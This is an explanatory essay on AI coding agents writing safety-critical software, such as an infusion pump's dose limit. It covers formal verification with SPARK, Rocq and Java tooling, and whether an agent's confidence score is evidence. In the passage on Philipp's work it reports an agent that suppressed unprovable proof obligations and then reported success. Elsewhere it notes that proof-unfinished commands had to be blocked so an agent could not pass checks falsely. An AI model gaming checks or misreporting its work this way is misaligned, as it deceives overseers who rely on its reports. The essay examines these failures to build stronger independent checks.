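# AI Agents in Safety-Critical Software: Engineering Controls, and Whether a Model's Confidence Is Evidence

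## What safety-critical software demands, and what an AI agent changes

Safety-critical software is software whose failure can kill or injure people or cause serious damage. It runs aircraft flight controls, nuclear shutdown systems, car brakes, medical devices and industrial plant. Over several decades, engineers have developed methods for building it and for justifying the belief that it is safe. AI agents now write and change some of this software. An agent is a language model that uses tools to do things such as edit files and run programs, taking many steps with little human input between them. An agent can also state a probability that its work is correct, and engineers disagree about whether that probability should count as evidence that the work can be trusted.

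Suppose a company makes infusion pumps, which feed a drug into a patient's vein at a programmed rate. The pump's software blocks doses above a limit, and the company asks an AI agent to make that limit depend on the patient's weight. A mistake in the change could let an overdose through or block a dose the patient needs.

It is hard to tell how often companies already use AI to write safety-critical code. RunSafe Security (2025), a vendor that sells protection for embedded software (the software inside devices), surveyed more than 200 people in the US, the UK and Germany who work on embedded systems in critical infrastructure, a field that includes medical devices, cars, energy and industrial control. Of these, 80.5% used AI tools in development and 83.5% had put AI-generated code into production systems. RunSafe gains if AI-generated code looks both common and risky. The second figure is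 also higher than the first, so some respondents had either stopped using the tools or read the questions loosely. Help Net Security's *From experiment to production, AI settles into embedded software development* adds that the production figure includes deployment "in limited cases", and that more respondents named testing and validation as a use (28%) than code generation (19%). The figure looks lower outside embedded work. Help Net Security's *AI-generated code risks reach security, legal, and compliance teams* (2026) reports a survey by Flux, another vendor, in which nearly half of engineering organizations ran AI-generated code in production. Neither figure separates agents that rewrite a module from tools that complete a line. The surveys seem to support only the conclusion that AI-written code is running in devices that can hurt people.

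### Hazards, levels and checks

Work on a safety-critical system begins with a search for hazards. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) defines a hazard as a circumstance with an unacceptable risk of leading to harm. Engineers search systematically, for instance by asking what would happen if each output came late, wrong or not at all. They change the design to remove or reduce each hazard, and then write requirements, which describe what the system must bring about in the world. A specification turns the requirements into defined behaviour for the software, and programmers write code to match it. For a drug pump, one hazard is an overdose, and the requirement is that no patient receives more than a safe amount for their weight. The specification would give the formula for that amount, the units, and what the pump does when nobody has entered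 a weight.

Verification checks whether software meets its specification, while validation checks whether the specification and the software built to it do what people need in use. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes the difference as building the system correctly versus building the right system. For example, a pump whose code correctly implements the specified formula passes verification, but it fails validation if that formula is wrong for premature babies.

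Bloomfield and Rushby define the terms slightly differently. They use "validation" for showing that the requirements make the system safe, and they divide verification into three tasks: showing that the specification captures the requirements, that the code satisfies the specification, and that any code no requirement called for does no unacceptable harm. They call the last task "innocuity". It matters a good deal with agents, because an agent that edits the dose check may also tidy the alarm code in the next file, and a test of the dose check alone would not reveal that change.

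How much checking software needs depends on its integrity level, a grade that a safety standard sets according to the harm a failure could cause. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels. DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, has levels from A to E, with A for software whose failure could bring down the aircraft. Higher levels call for more kinds of analysis and for independence, meaning that someone other than the author checks the work. Independence matters because a programmer who misreads a limit per kilogram per hour as a limit per kilogram per day will make the same mistake in the code and in the tests, so the tests won't catch it.

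All this material goes into an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In Bloomfield and Rushby's account, claims state properties of the system or its surroundings, evidence consists of observations, measurements or experiments, and an argument links the evidence to small claims and the small claims to larger ones, up to a single top claim. The pump's top claim might be that it will not deliver an overdose in hospital use. Claims about the formula, the code, the weight entry screen and the motor would sit beneath it, each supported by test reports, proofs or clinical data. At the strictest levels, testing alone cannot support such a case, because it would require far more tests than anyone could perform. The case must therefore also give reasons, based on how the software was designed and built, to think that it contains few or no faults.

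An agent complicates this last part. Much of what Bloomfield and Rushby write concerns AI that runs inside the finished system, such as a self-driving car's vision software, where nobody can inspect the learned component as they would ordinary code. A coding agent produces ordinary code, which people can read, test and sometimes prove things about. But they cannot as easily examine the process that produced the code, and an assurance case normally relies partly on that process.

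### How a coding agent works

Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, divide an agent into a model, a harness and an environment. The agent acts for a user or institution that delegates authority to it. The model proposes the next step. The harness is the surrounding program that supplies instructions, offers tools, stores earlier results, limits what the model may access and determines when a run ends. The environment is whatever the actions change, here the pump's source files and the machine that compiles and tests them.

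The three run in a loop. The model receives the request and produces an action, such as a search for the phrase "dose limit". The harness carries out the search and adds the text it finds to the model's input. The model then produces another action, such as opening a file, changing some lines or running the tests. If a test fails, the harness adds the error message to the input, and it shapes the next edit. The loop ends when the model's output marks the task complete or the harness stops it, and usually the model then writes a summary of what it did.

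Since the harness shapes what the model can see and do, a success rate measures the model and harness together. Zhu and Cai point to earlier work on a coding agent in which the design of its commands and feedback materially changed its behaviour. They also insist that someone must compare the resulting state of the world with the goal to find out whether an agent succeeded, and that asking the same model is no substitute. This applies directly to the pump, because the agent's closing summary is another output of the model that wrote the code.

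Agents can be given sizeable jobs. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of real programming problems, where a typical solution changes 107 lines across about four files. An agent's run on one task took up to roughly 15 minutes. A person may well need longer to understand a change of that size in unfamiliar code.

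### More code than reviewers can read

In most software teams, the main human check is code review. A programmer submits a set of changes, called a pull request, and a colleague reads it before it is merged into the main code. This worked tolerably well while writing code took longer than reading it.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed one company as AI came to write about 90% of its pull requests. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. Approvals without comments also roughly doubled. The company kept up by routing work around human reviewers through AI review and automatic approval, not because reviewers read faster. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites a similar pattern in broader data, though a vendor, Faros AI, compiled them. Among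 more than 10,000 developers, teams with high AI adoption merged 98% more pull requests, the average request grew by 154%, and review time rose 91%.

The evidence that people neglect AI-written code in particular is weaker. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI repositories from 224 organizations. About 80% of pull requests without traces of AI had at least one formal review by a human other than the author. The rate for those with traces of AI was lower by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. This suggests that the gap depends more on who submits the code, perhaps a few very prolific people, than on the use of AI.

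Reviews can also become shallow even when people keep doing them. LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, surveyed 377 specialists in the US and Europe, and Inc. Russia reports that 82% said staff still checked most or all AI-generated code by hand, but 58% said that people grasped only the general intent of the code. The survey also bears on the independence of reviews, since 47% said that their companies have AI agents check code that the same systems wrote. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), which combined a survey with interviews, found that 79% of respondents used AI to understand pull requests or guide their reviews, but its results do not support the idea that this solves the problem of review volume.

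A quick reading of the code may also miss the faults that matter most. Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code* (2026) describes a survey by New Relic, which sells monitoring tools. Leaders in the survey rated AI-generated code above their own staff's at submission, while production incidents increased. The code's weaknesses were in unusual inputs, timing and complicated changes of state, which are hard to spot by reading.

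All these figures come from ordinary commercial or open-source software, where a team may merge a change that nobody has read properly. A pump manufacturer has less freedom to do that, so the same pressure would create a growing review queue, and the manufacturer would badly want a way to tell which changes need less reading. One proposal is a confidence gate, which accepts outputs scored above a threshold and sends the rest to human reviewers, so it works only if the score is reliable.

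### Forms of model confidence

Engineers can get a confidence score out of a language model in several ways, and the numbers do not mean the same thing.

The most direct source of a confidence figure is the model's token probabilities. A model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each candidate. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole text, which measures how expected the wording is. Renaming a variable changes this probability without changing what the program does, and a common programming mistake may score as highly probable.

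Another option is to ask the model for a percentage. The reply, say "92%", is generated text, and nothing in the mechanism forces it to match how often the model succeeds. A variation is to show the model its finished answer, ask "is this correct?", and read the probability it assigns to "yes". This also uses token probabilities, but for a verdict on the work rather than the wording of the code.

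To measure agreement among repeated samples, the harness runs the same request ten times and compares the results. Semantic entropy, a method that Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar published in 2023, groups answers that mean the same and measures how widely the samples spread across the groups. The entropy is the sum of −p log p over the groups, where p is each group's share of the samples, and it is zero when all the samples agree. For code, "mean the same" has to become something like "behave the same on a set of inputs". Agreement shows that the model is consistent but not that it is correct, since ten drafts of the pump's dose check can all confuse pounds with kilograms.

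Finally, a second model can score the first one's work. The judge can be a general-purpose model given instructions for scoring, or a model trained for the purpose on examples of success and failure. It may differ little from the model it scores. In the main experiments by Kaddour and colleagues, the judge was another copy of the model that had written the patch (the proposed code change), with different instructions and read-only access to the files.

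An agent's confidence score is more complicated because it has to cover a whole chain of searches, edits and test runs. Kaddour and colleagues define it as the probability that an agent built on a particular model succeeds at a task, given the information available when someone asks for the score. That information may be only the task request, a half-finished run, or the completed patch, so one agent can yield several different scores for the same job.

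### Two meanings of "evidence"

People who argue over whether such a score is evidence often switch between two senses of "evidence", which causes part of the dispute.

A model's high confidence score is evidence that a patch is correct if correct patches get high scores more often than wrong ones do. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of that evidence. It is the probability that a correct patch gets a high score, divided by the probability that a wrong patch does. If the ratio is 1, a high score carries no information about whether the patch is correct. Multiplying the odds of correctness before seeing the score by this ratio gives the odds after seeing a high score.

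Kaddour and colleagues supply most of the numbers for an example. Pooled over three models and all their ways of asking, 62% of the predictions about failing patches put the chance of success at 0.7 or above. One of the models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex, solved 35% of the tasks. Assume, since an illustration needs some figure, that 80% of correct patches also score 0.7 or above. Then

P(correct, given a high score) = (0.80 × 0.35) / (0.80 × 0.35 + 0.62 × 0.65) = 0.28 / 0.683 ≈ 0.41.

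Out of 100 patches, 35 are correct and 65 are wrong. A gate at 0.7 accepts 28 of the correct ones and about 40 of the wrong ones. A high score therefore raises the probability that a patch is correct from 35% to about 41%, a likelihood ratio of roughly 1.3. The share of correct patches that score high is an assumption, but it does not matter much. Even if all 35 did, the probability would rise to only 46%.

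The 35% reflects models from around the start of 2026 on difficult tasks. A better agent would start from a higher prior, but with the same likelihood ratio, its score would be no stronger as evidence. A high score would raise a prior of 90% only to 92%. The score would be more informative if wrong patches seldom received a high one. If only 5% of them did, a high score would raise the original 35% to about 90%. Confidence can therefore be stronger or weaker evidence, and people can measure how strong it is.

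Evidence in an assurance case must also be reviewable and independent of what it supports. Reviewable means that an outsider can examine how the evidence was produced and repeat the process if necessary. Suppose the agent reports 92% confidence in the new dose check. A reviewer can record the number but cannot trace it to a formula, a test or a reading of the specification. If the agent misread the specification, the code and the score both come from the same misreading, so the score would probably be high anyway. A log of tests that a separate team wrote from the specification is easier to review and more independent.

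Evidence can meet the demands of an assurance case and still carry little weight in the other sense. A test suite so thin that 62% of wrong patches pass it is no more informative than the score in the example, however tidy and independent the report. An agent's scores, in turn, might meet some of those demands. Bloomfield and Rushby allow evidence about how a system was built as well as about the system itself, and a careful record of how often an agent's past scores proved right looks like evidence of that kind. An assessor could review the record even though nobody can review the single score. Engineers disagree about whether this is enough to let the score into the pump's assurance case.

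They take four basic positions. The first is that only a check independent of the agent, such as a proof or tests written by others, can support a claim that its code is correct. The second is that a confidence score can count as evidence once someone has measured how often outputs with similar scores are correct on comparable work. The third is that safety should come from the system around the agent, through small checked steps, rules enforced by ordinary software, and feedback from use, so that no single output needs much trust. The fourth is that people must be able to follow what the agent did and why, because they are accountable for the pump when it reaches a patient.

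## The view that only an independent check counts

Some engineers would give the agent's confidence no weight. They treat the agent as a fast, cheap and unreliable producer of code, and they leave the decision to accept that code to tools and people that had no part in writing it. Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, applied this rule to a large body of security software, using GNATprove, a program that tries to prove the agent's code correct. AdaCore's *AI Code Generation for Safety-Critical Software*, from November 2026, carries the headline "No One Should Trust AI to Write Their Code". AdaCore has a commercial interest in the matter because it sells GNATprove, but the argument does not depend on that interest.

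### Why the agent's opinion drops out

A high score from GPT-5.2-Codex had an estimated likelihood ratio of only 1.3. If a checking tool never accepts code that breaks its specification, the probability that wrong code passes is zero, and the likelihood ratio of a pass has no upper limit. Code that passes meets its specification whether the agent succeeds 35% of the time or 90%. If the pump's new dose check passes, the agent's 92% confidence adds no evidence that the code meets its specification, and if it fails, the 92% cannot replace the missing proof. The team would therefore make the same decision without the score.

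Real tools have bugs, so the probability is not exactly zero, and safety standards may ask for evidence that the tool itself is reliable (tool qualification). Still, an assessor can examine a proof tool's verdict far more easily than a score. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes such tools' feedback as binary, automatic and deterministic. An assessor can therefore rerun the tool on the same files and expect the same answer. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026) sums up the attraction as "trust is free". The tool rejects incorrect proofs, so the only difficulty is finding a correct one.

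The prover's verdict also does not depend on which model wrote the code. Philipp switched from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, mainly to save money, and observed no change in quality. A team that relied on measured confidence would presumably have to measure it again after such a switch. This isn't necessary with a prover, although a worse model may take longer to produce code that passes.

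All this assumes that the check does not share the agent's mistakes. An engineer at AdaCore asked an agent to write requirements for an existing sensor-management service and then write tests from those requirements. The engineer had not told the agent not to read the service's C++ code, so it read the code and used it to write the tests. Such tests tend to confirm whatever the code already does. For the pump, people who hold this view would want a safety engineer to write the dose rule from clinical data, and the tests to come from that rule.

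Some developers think all this checking will soon look old-fashioned. At a 2025 conference described in Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025), several attendees compared language models to compilers, which translate source code into machine code. They argued that programmers once distrusted compilers too, and now hardly anyone reads the output. The security firm disputes the analogy, which overlooks the need for a specification. A C program has a defined meaning, so people can check whether a compiler preserved it, and researchers have proved that one C compiler, CompCert, does. The request "make the dose limit depend on weight" has no such meaning until somebody writes a specification. A prover can then check the agent's code against it, and people may have good reason to read less of the code.

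### How deductive verification works

Deductive verification checks whether a program meets its specification by generating a list of logical statements and trying to prove each one. A test runs the program on particular inputs, while a proof covers every input the specification allows.

The programmer first writes a contract for each part of the program. The contract has a precondition, which must be true when another part calls this one, and a postcondition, which must be true when this part finishes. The example below is in SPARK, a version of the Ada programming language with features removed so that tools can analyse it. The code sets the pump's rate from the rate a nurse requests, with a limit of 5 units per hour per kilogram of body weight.

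```
procedure Set_Rate (Requested, Weight : in Natural;
                    Rate : out Natural)
  with Pre  => Weight in 1 .. 300,
       Post => Rate <= 5 * Weight;
```

Suppose the old software had a fixed limit of 350 units per hour, which is right for a 70 kg adult. The agent writes a first draft that still accepts any request up to 350 and applies the new limit only above that. The verification tool follows each path through the draft and produces a proof obligation, a statement that must hold for the postcondition to be true. Writing W for the weight and Q for the requested rate, the obligation for the path that accepts the request is

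1 ≤ W ≤ 300 and Q ≤ 350 together imply Q ≤ 5W.

The tool passes this to an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, which searches for values that make a logical formula true and can reason about arithmetic. The solver looks for values that make the left side true and the right side false. Here it could find W = 10 and Q = 100, a small child who would receive 100 units per hour when the limit is 50. These values are a counterexample, from which the agent can see fairly precisely what is wrong. Tests that used only a 70 kg patient would have passed.

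The agent changes the condition so that the software accepts a request only when Q ≤ 5W. A counterexample to the new obligation would require Q to be both at most 5W and greater than 5W. The solver shows that no such values exist, which discharges the obligation for every weight and request the contract allows.

The tool also generates obligations that nobody wrote into the contract, such as that 5 × W must fit into the computer's integer type. A weight of 500 million would overflow it, but the precondition rules that out. The tool must in turn prove the precondition at each point where the program calls the procedure. IEEE SecDev's *SPARK Tutorial Slides* (2019) show this with a procedure that replaces one character in a five-character string. GNATprove proves the precondition for a call at position 2, but flags a call at position 10 and gives that value as an example of how the precondition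 can fail.

A solver cannot try every possible number of repetitions of a loop, so the programmer supplies a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and stays true after each pass. Suppose the pump adds up the drug it delivered over n hours, with an hourly limit L. A suitable invariant is that after k hours the total T is at most kL. The tool must prove that this holds at the start, when both sides are zero. It must also prove that one more hour preserves it: if T ≤ kL and the next hour's dose r is at most L, then T + r ≤ (k + 1)L. When the loop ends, k equals n, so the total is at most nL. Finding the right invariant for a more complicated loop can take an expert a long time.

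Sometimes the solver neither proves an obligation nor finds a counterexample. The statement may be false, or it may be true but too hard for the solver's methods. A person can then build the proof in an interactive theorem prover such as Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle or Lean, using commands called tactics. In Rocq, a small trusted core called the kernel checks the finished proof.

A proof shows only that code satisfies its contract, which may leave out important requirements. A procedure that always set the pump's rate to zero would satisfy the postcondition above while depriving the patient of the drug. SPARK users therefore distinguish between levels of proof. At a modest level, GNATprove shows that the code has no run-time errors, such as overflows or reads outside an array. At the highest level, functional correctness, it shows that the code computes what a full specification requires.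 That specification is often a ghost model, extra code that describes the intended result for the prover and never runs in the product.

### An agent working under a prover

Philipp works at secunet, a German security company, and had agents write cryptography and network software that runs without an ordinary operating system. This is security software, not safety-critical software in the narrow sense, but makers of high-integrity systems use the same SPARK tools.

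The method is a verifier-driven loop, in which the agent uses the tools' error messages to guide its next attempt. The agent starts from a published standard or a description in plain language. It writes tests, then contracts, then the code with its loop invariants and ghost code. It runs the tests and GNATprove, and sorts each unproved obligation by its likely cause: a real bug, a missing contract, a weak invariant, a missing statement about what a procedure leaves unchanged, or a limit of the prover. It tries easy repairs, such as tighter number ranges, before it gives the solvers more time. The agent works from a file of instructions and worked examples, which it updated after each project to improve the advice for the next.

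Philipp uses four layers of automatic checks, ordered from strongest to weakest:

- Proof obligations cover all inputs, but only for properties that somebody has written down or that the tool generates.
- Known-answer tests compare the output, byte for byte, with results that standards bodies publish for particular inputs.
- Interoperability tests connect the software to independent programs, such as OpenSSH for remote login, and show whether the two understand each other.
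- Timing tests look for code whose running time depends on a secret key, since an attacker could measure the time and learn something about the key.

A human supervisor chose the overall design and reviewed the specifications, but wrote no code, contracts or proof steps. The supervisor also watched for attempts to evade the checks. This was necessary because in one early project the agent suppressed obligations it could not prove and then reported success. That episode supports Philipp's low opinion of agents' reports, though it also means the prover was not enough without human supervision.

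In total, GNATprove discharged 49,280 obligations across about 77,700 lines of code. That total alone is a poor measure of how much Philipp proved, because the level of proof varied between modules.

| Software | What the proofs establish | Main other checks | Obligations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash functions (SHA-2, SHA-3), AES encryption, X25519 key exchange | Functional correctness | Published test results; timing tests for AES and X25519 | 34,820 for the whole cryptographic library |
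| Ed25519 signatures and all post-quantum schemes | No run-time errors | Published test results; timing tests for some | Included above |
| Certificate authority | Functional correctness for the parsers, no run-time errors for the rest | Unit tests; use in TLS connections | 2,696 |
| TLS 1.3 and Matrix messaging client | No run-time errors | OpenSSL, matrix.org, published test results | 3,496 |
| IKEv2, which sets up VPN connections | No run-time errors | strongSwan | 2,039 |
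| SSH remote login | No run-time errors | OpenSSH | 1,190 |
| Hash map (a lookup table) | Functional correctness | Unit tests | 5,039 |

The network protocols and the post-quantum schemes, which aim to resist attack by quantum computers, have proofs that they will not overflow or read the wrong memory, but not that they compute the right answer. Philipp depends on the weaker checks to check correctness, and these caught defects in code for which GNATprove had discharged every proof obligation. A human wrote the hash map's code and contracts, so excluding it lowers the total for agent-written software to 44,241.

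The SMT solvers could not prove two obligations, one in a post-quantum scheme and one in AES. The agent proved both in Isabelle, and the prover's kernel again checked the proofs. The agents finished every module that Philipp attempted. He abandoned only a brief attempt to have the agent prove that P ≠ NP, an open problem in mathematics, because no tool could measure whether it was getting closer. Philipp concludes that the strength of the feedback limits what an agent can reliably achieve.

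SPARK agents have improved quickly. In *Verifying LLM-Generated Code in the Context of Software Verification with Ada/SPARK*, Cramer and McIntyre (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to add missing annotations to programs written by people. According to Philipp, they succeeded on 50.7% of the benchmark. A year later, Philipp's agents were writing the programs, contracts and annotations. The tasks differ, so the results don't give a rate of improvement, but the newer task is clearly larger.

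### Proof for teams that write Java

Few companies write SPARK, and many will not change languages to use a prover. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tried to bring the same kind of loop to Java with FORGE. The agent, again Claude Opus 4.8, writes ordinary Java from a list of requirements. FORGE then translates the Java into mathematical models and checks those, so the developer never has to read a formal specification.

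The translation goes through a state machine, which describes the program's operating modes and the events that move it between them. FORGE produces inputs for three verifiers that look for different faults. Dafny checks contracts on individual transitions. FDR4 searches the whole machine's behaviour for deadlock, where the controller can no longer respond to any event, and for endless internal activity. Isabelle proves that certain properties hold in every state and that every state has some operation available. When a verifier reports a failure, FORGE traces it to the relevant Java code and writes a correction for the agent's next attempt. A further check rejects trivially true obligations, since a verifier would pass them without showing anything about the program.

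One fault shows why Wei and colleagues use several verifiers. A robot that searches for gas leaks had a final mode in which its controller did nothing. Dafny and FDR4 accepted the program, but Isabelle could not complete its proof because no operation covered that mode. The correction was an instruction for the agent to add an idle step.

Wei and colleagues tested FORGE on a small ground robot, a safety controller for an underwater vehicle and the gas-detecting robot. The programs ranged from 221 to 618 lines of Java and had 23 to 81 requirements. They ran the loop five times on each, and all 15 runs satisfied every verifier after two or three iterations. They also had the agent write each program ten times in a single pass with no feedback, and none of those 30 drafts satisfied all the verifiers.

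The comparison of 15 out of 15 with 0 out of 30 makes the single drafts look worse than they may have been. Eleven of them did not compile, including all ten for the gas-detecting robot, and an ordinary compiler would have caught that. All ten drafts for the ground robot clashed with a reserved word in the verification tools, which is weak evidence of how the robot would have behaved. The drafts for the underwater vehicle are better evidence, because nine of the ten compiled and Dafny rejected every draft that reached it.

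Another experiment addresses part of this problem. Wei and colleagues ran the loop 15 more times, showing the agent errors from compilation and translation but hiding the verifiers' results. The loop stopped once the visible checks passed, and all 15 programs still failed at least one verifier. Ten of these runs had gone through two iterations, the median for the full loop, so the full loop's fixes came from the verifiers' feedback rather than from a second attempt alone. The experiment did not test whether the agent would eventually have found the faults with many more rounds of unguided revision, but nothing in the results suggests that it would.

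Dafny was the only verifier to flag a fault in six of the 15 final programs, and Isabelle was the only one in two. A team that dropped either would have passed faulty programs. FDR4 was never the only verifier to flag a fault, so it added no detections in this sample, though three small programs are not much to judge it by.

FORGE has limits that matter to anyone who would use it on a pump. All three programs are small controllers that respond to events and fit the style of robot modelling for which Wei and colleagues built their translator. The agent may use only a restricted form of Java, because the translator cannot handle several common features. Safety engineers are used to such restrictions, but a manufacturer would have to rewrite existing code that breaks them. Wei and colleagues took the case studies from elsewhere but wrote the structured requirements themselves, and they tested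 only one model.

A more basic gap is that FORGE generates Dafny's contracts from the Java program. If the agent wrote the wrong stopping distance into the Java, the contract would probably contain the same error and the proof would succeed. FORGE does check that each requirement has some code attached to it, but Wei and colleagues acknowledge that this finds missing code, not incorrect code. They also have not shown that the translation always preserves the program's meaning. They describe the results as evidence that an engineer can review, and as a step toward certification.

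### Agents that write the proofs

SMT solvers handle most routine obligations. The rest used to need a specialist, but agents have started to take over that work. Tu, Zhao and colleagues built AutoRocq, an agent that writes proofs in Rocq (*Agentic Verification of Software Systems*, 2026, first released in November 2025). At each step it can try a tactic or query Rocq for definitions and known results that might help. When Rocq rejects a tactic, the error goes back to the model.

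AutoRocq, running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, proved 198 (31%) of 641 obligations that simple tactics could not settle. The obligations came from 131 C programs, averaging 43 lines each, from a software verification competition. The best earlier tool proved about a tenth fewer. On 60 obligations from the Linux kernel, AutoRocq proved 12, or 18 when it could also call an automatic prover. On one obligation, Rocq rejected 48 of the 59 steps AutoRocq tried, yet AutoRocq finished in under three minutes, while a human expert took 20. The failed steps took some time and money but did no harm, because Rocq's kernel checked the finished proof.

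These results were modest, and newer work has improved on them. *ProofCoder* (Afonso, Lynce and colleagues, 2026) gave an agent more freedom to inspect and edit its proof, much as a coding agent edits a program. The agent was tested on the 200 most complex of the competition obligations and on 80 from the Linux kernel. With a newer model, gpt-6-sol, it proved 60% of each set (120 and 48). The original AutoRocq had proved 70 of the 200, and switching it to gpt-6-sol raised that to 94, so roughly half the improvement came from the newer model and half from the new design.

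One example shows how the feedback helps. A program goes through an array, with the invariant that every element before position i is a valid 32-bit integer. The element at position i is also known to be valid, from a separate fact. The task is to prove that the element at position j is valid for every j ≤ i. ProofCoder first applied the invariant directly, and Rocq's feedback showed that this required j < i, when only j ≤ i was known. ProofCoder then split the proof into two cases, using the invariant for j < i and the separate fact for j = i. AutoRocq found the same split but could not finish the case j = i and used up its budget.

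ProofCoder kept the parts of a proof that worked and replaced only the part that failed. When Afonso and colleagues made it start again after every error, its successes fell from 120 to 81 on the competition obligations and from 48 to 24 on the Linux ones. Detailed feedback therefore seems to help the agent much more when it can make local repairs.

Kan and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.7 to prove results, one at a time, from Iris, a large Rocq library for reasoning about programs whose parts run simultaneously and share memory. The surrounding software checked each attempt with Rocq's kernel, returned any error, and allowed up to 30 tries. It also blocked commands for leaving a proof unfinished, because the agent could otherwise have passed the check without proving anything. The agent proved all 4,257 results in the library's four core modules. It also proved all 318 results in another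 library, reglang, where earlier language-model provers had proved about one in eight.

Iris is a public library, so the model may have seen its proofs during training. Kan and colleagues also gave the agent 72 Iris results to prove that nobody had yet translated into Lean. It proved them all, but the Rocq versions might still have helped. More importantly, experts had already written the statements in Iris, and the existing proofs show that they are true. A pump manufacturer has no such assurance about its proof obligations, which may be false because the code is wrong or because somebody wrote a bad invariant.

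That difference also affects how to read the 60%. Nobody knows how many of ProofCoder's remaining obligations are provable, because Tu and colleagues had a language model propose the loop invariants and kept those that survived testing. Testing can expose a false invariant but cannot show that one is always true. A program is proven to meet its specification only when the prover has accepted all of its obligations. The competition programs produced about five difficult obligations each, so an agent that proves 60% of them will leave many programs with unproved obligations for a specialist to handle.

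### What proof costs now

The usual objection is that formal verification takes too much work, and for a long time the figures supported this. Tu and colleagues note that verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took 22 person-years. The CompCert proofs took six person-years and ran to 100,000 lines, eight times the length of the compiler. Few companies could justify that much work, even for software that can kill people.

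Philipp's figures are very different. Two post-quantum schemes and the SSH prototype together needed about 16 hours of supervision and €150 in model fees. For one of those schemes, FrodoKEM, he could compare the agent directly with a junior SPARK developer, who had needed about six weeks, or 240 working hours, to write a comparable version and prove it free of run-time errors. The agent's version took about six hours of a supervisor's time, a ratio of 40. Counting the time spent on review and on building the agent's instruction file lowers the ratio to about 20.

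The claimed saving of 20 to 40 times rests on that single comparison, and Philipp calls it illustrative. The comparison involves one junior developer, and a senior one might have been faster. It also covers only the lower level of proof, so it gives no ratio for functional correctness, which accounted for much of the expense of seL4 and CompCert. But even if the estimate is five times too high, the saving would still be large enough to make proof practical for more projects.

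The cost of individual proofs has fallen too. AutoRocq spent an average of $1.22 per obligation with GPT-4.1, and ProofCoder spent about 8 cents per competition obligation and 18 cents per Linux obligation, although the two studies counted costs somewhat differently. These model fees hardly matter beside an engineer's salary. The larger expense will be proving the obligations that the agent fails to prove, which are probably the hardest, and repairing old proofs invalidated by changes to the code or specification. Agents may be able to do much of that repair, but these figures don't include its cost.

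None of them include the full effort of writing a good specification either. Cryptography is unusually favourable here because its standards define the correct output exactly, standards bodies publish test results, and independent programs exist to test against. AdaCore says that an AI wrote and proved AES and two other cryptographic algorithms in SPARK with no human guidance, starting from mathematical specifications that the US National Security Agency had already written. That is a vendor's claim, but it fits the pattern in the other work, where agents do best when somebody else has stated precisely what the program must do. Philipp suggests that standards bodies should publish more specifications in a form that software can read.

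No standards body publishes the correct output for a particular company's weight-based dose limit, and no other pump implements the same rule. The manufacturer could now get a proof of its dose check quite cheaply, but it would still have to pay for the clinical work behind the formula, for people to turn that formula into a contract, and for tests by someone who has not seen the agent's code.

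## The view that measured confidence can count as evidence

A proof covers only what somebody wrote into the contract. The pump's software also contains alarm messages, a weight entry screen and a fault log, and most of that code will never have a formal specification. Tests can cover more of it, but somebody has to write them and build an environment to run them. Reviewers cannot read every change carefully, and without some score, the manufacturer relies on habit or guesswork to choose which changes they read closely.

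People who defend confidence scores want to treat them as measurements. Doctors use a blood test because somebody compared its results with the later diagnoses of many patients. A software team can test a confidence score the same way. It takes outputs that somebody has already checked and counts how often those with similar scores were correct, and anyone who doubts the result can repeat the count.

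This lets them answer the objection that an agent's code and its score may both come from the same misreading of the specification. If misreadings often produce wrong code with high scores, those cases appear in the count and lower the accuracy recorded for high scores. The team needs to know only how often the score fails, not why. But this answer holds only if the check that supplied the known outcomes doesn't share the misreading, and if future work resembles the work in the count. The second condition has proved harder to meet.

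Few researchers suggest that a score should replace other checks. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, describe using a signal that takes few resources to decide which outputs need more resource-intensive checks. Spiess, Gros and colleagues (2024), in *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code*, imagine a team that reviews high-confidence code quickly and medium-confidence code carefully, and rejects the rest or rewrites the request.

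### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often outputs are correct, so that about 80% of outputs scored 0.8 are correct. It discriminates if correct outputs tend to get higher scores than wrong ones. A score can have either property without the other, and researchers measure them separately.

Suppose an agent writes ten patches. It gives five of them a score of 0.9, and four of those are correct. It gives the other five a score of 0.6, and two of those are correct. Overall, six of the ten are correct.

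Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between score and accuracy. To calculate it, the team groups outputs by score, takes the gap in each group, and weights each gap by the group's share of the outputs:

ECE = 0.5 × |0.8 − 0.9| + 0.5 × |0.4 − 0.6| = 0.15.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between each score and the outcome, where a correct output counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A correct patch scored 0.9 contributes 0.01, while a wrong patch scored 0.9 contributes 0.81. The average over the ten patches is 0.225, and lower is better. The Brier score splits into three parts, as

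Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

- Reliability uses the same gaps as ECE, but squared: 0.5 × 0.1² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.025. Despite the name, a low value is good.
- Resolution measures how far each group's accuracy lies from the overall accuracy: 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.6)² + 0.5 × (0.4 − 0.6)² = 0.04. A high value is good, because it means that the score separates better outputs from worse ones.
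- Uncertainty depends only on the share of correct outputs: 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.

These give 0.025 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.225, as before.

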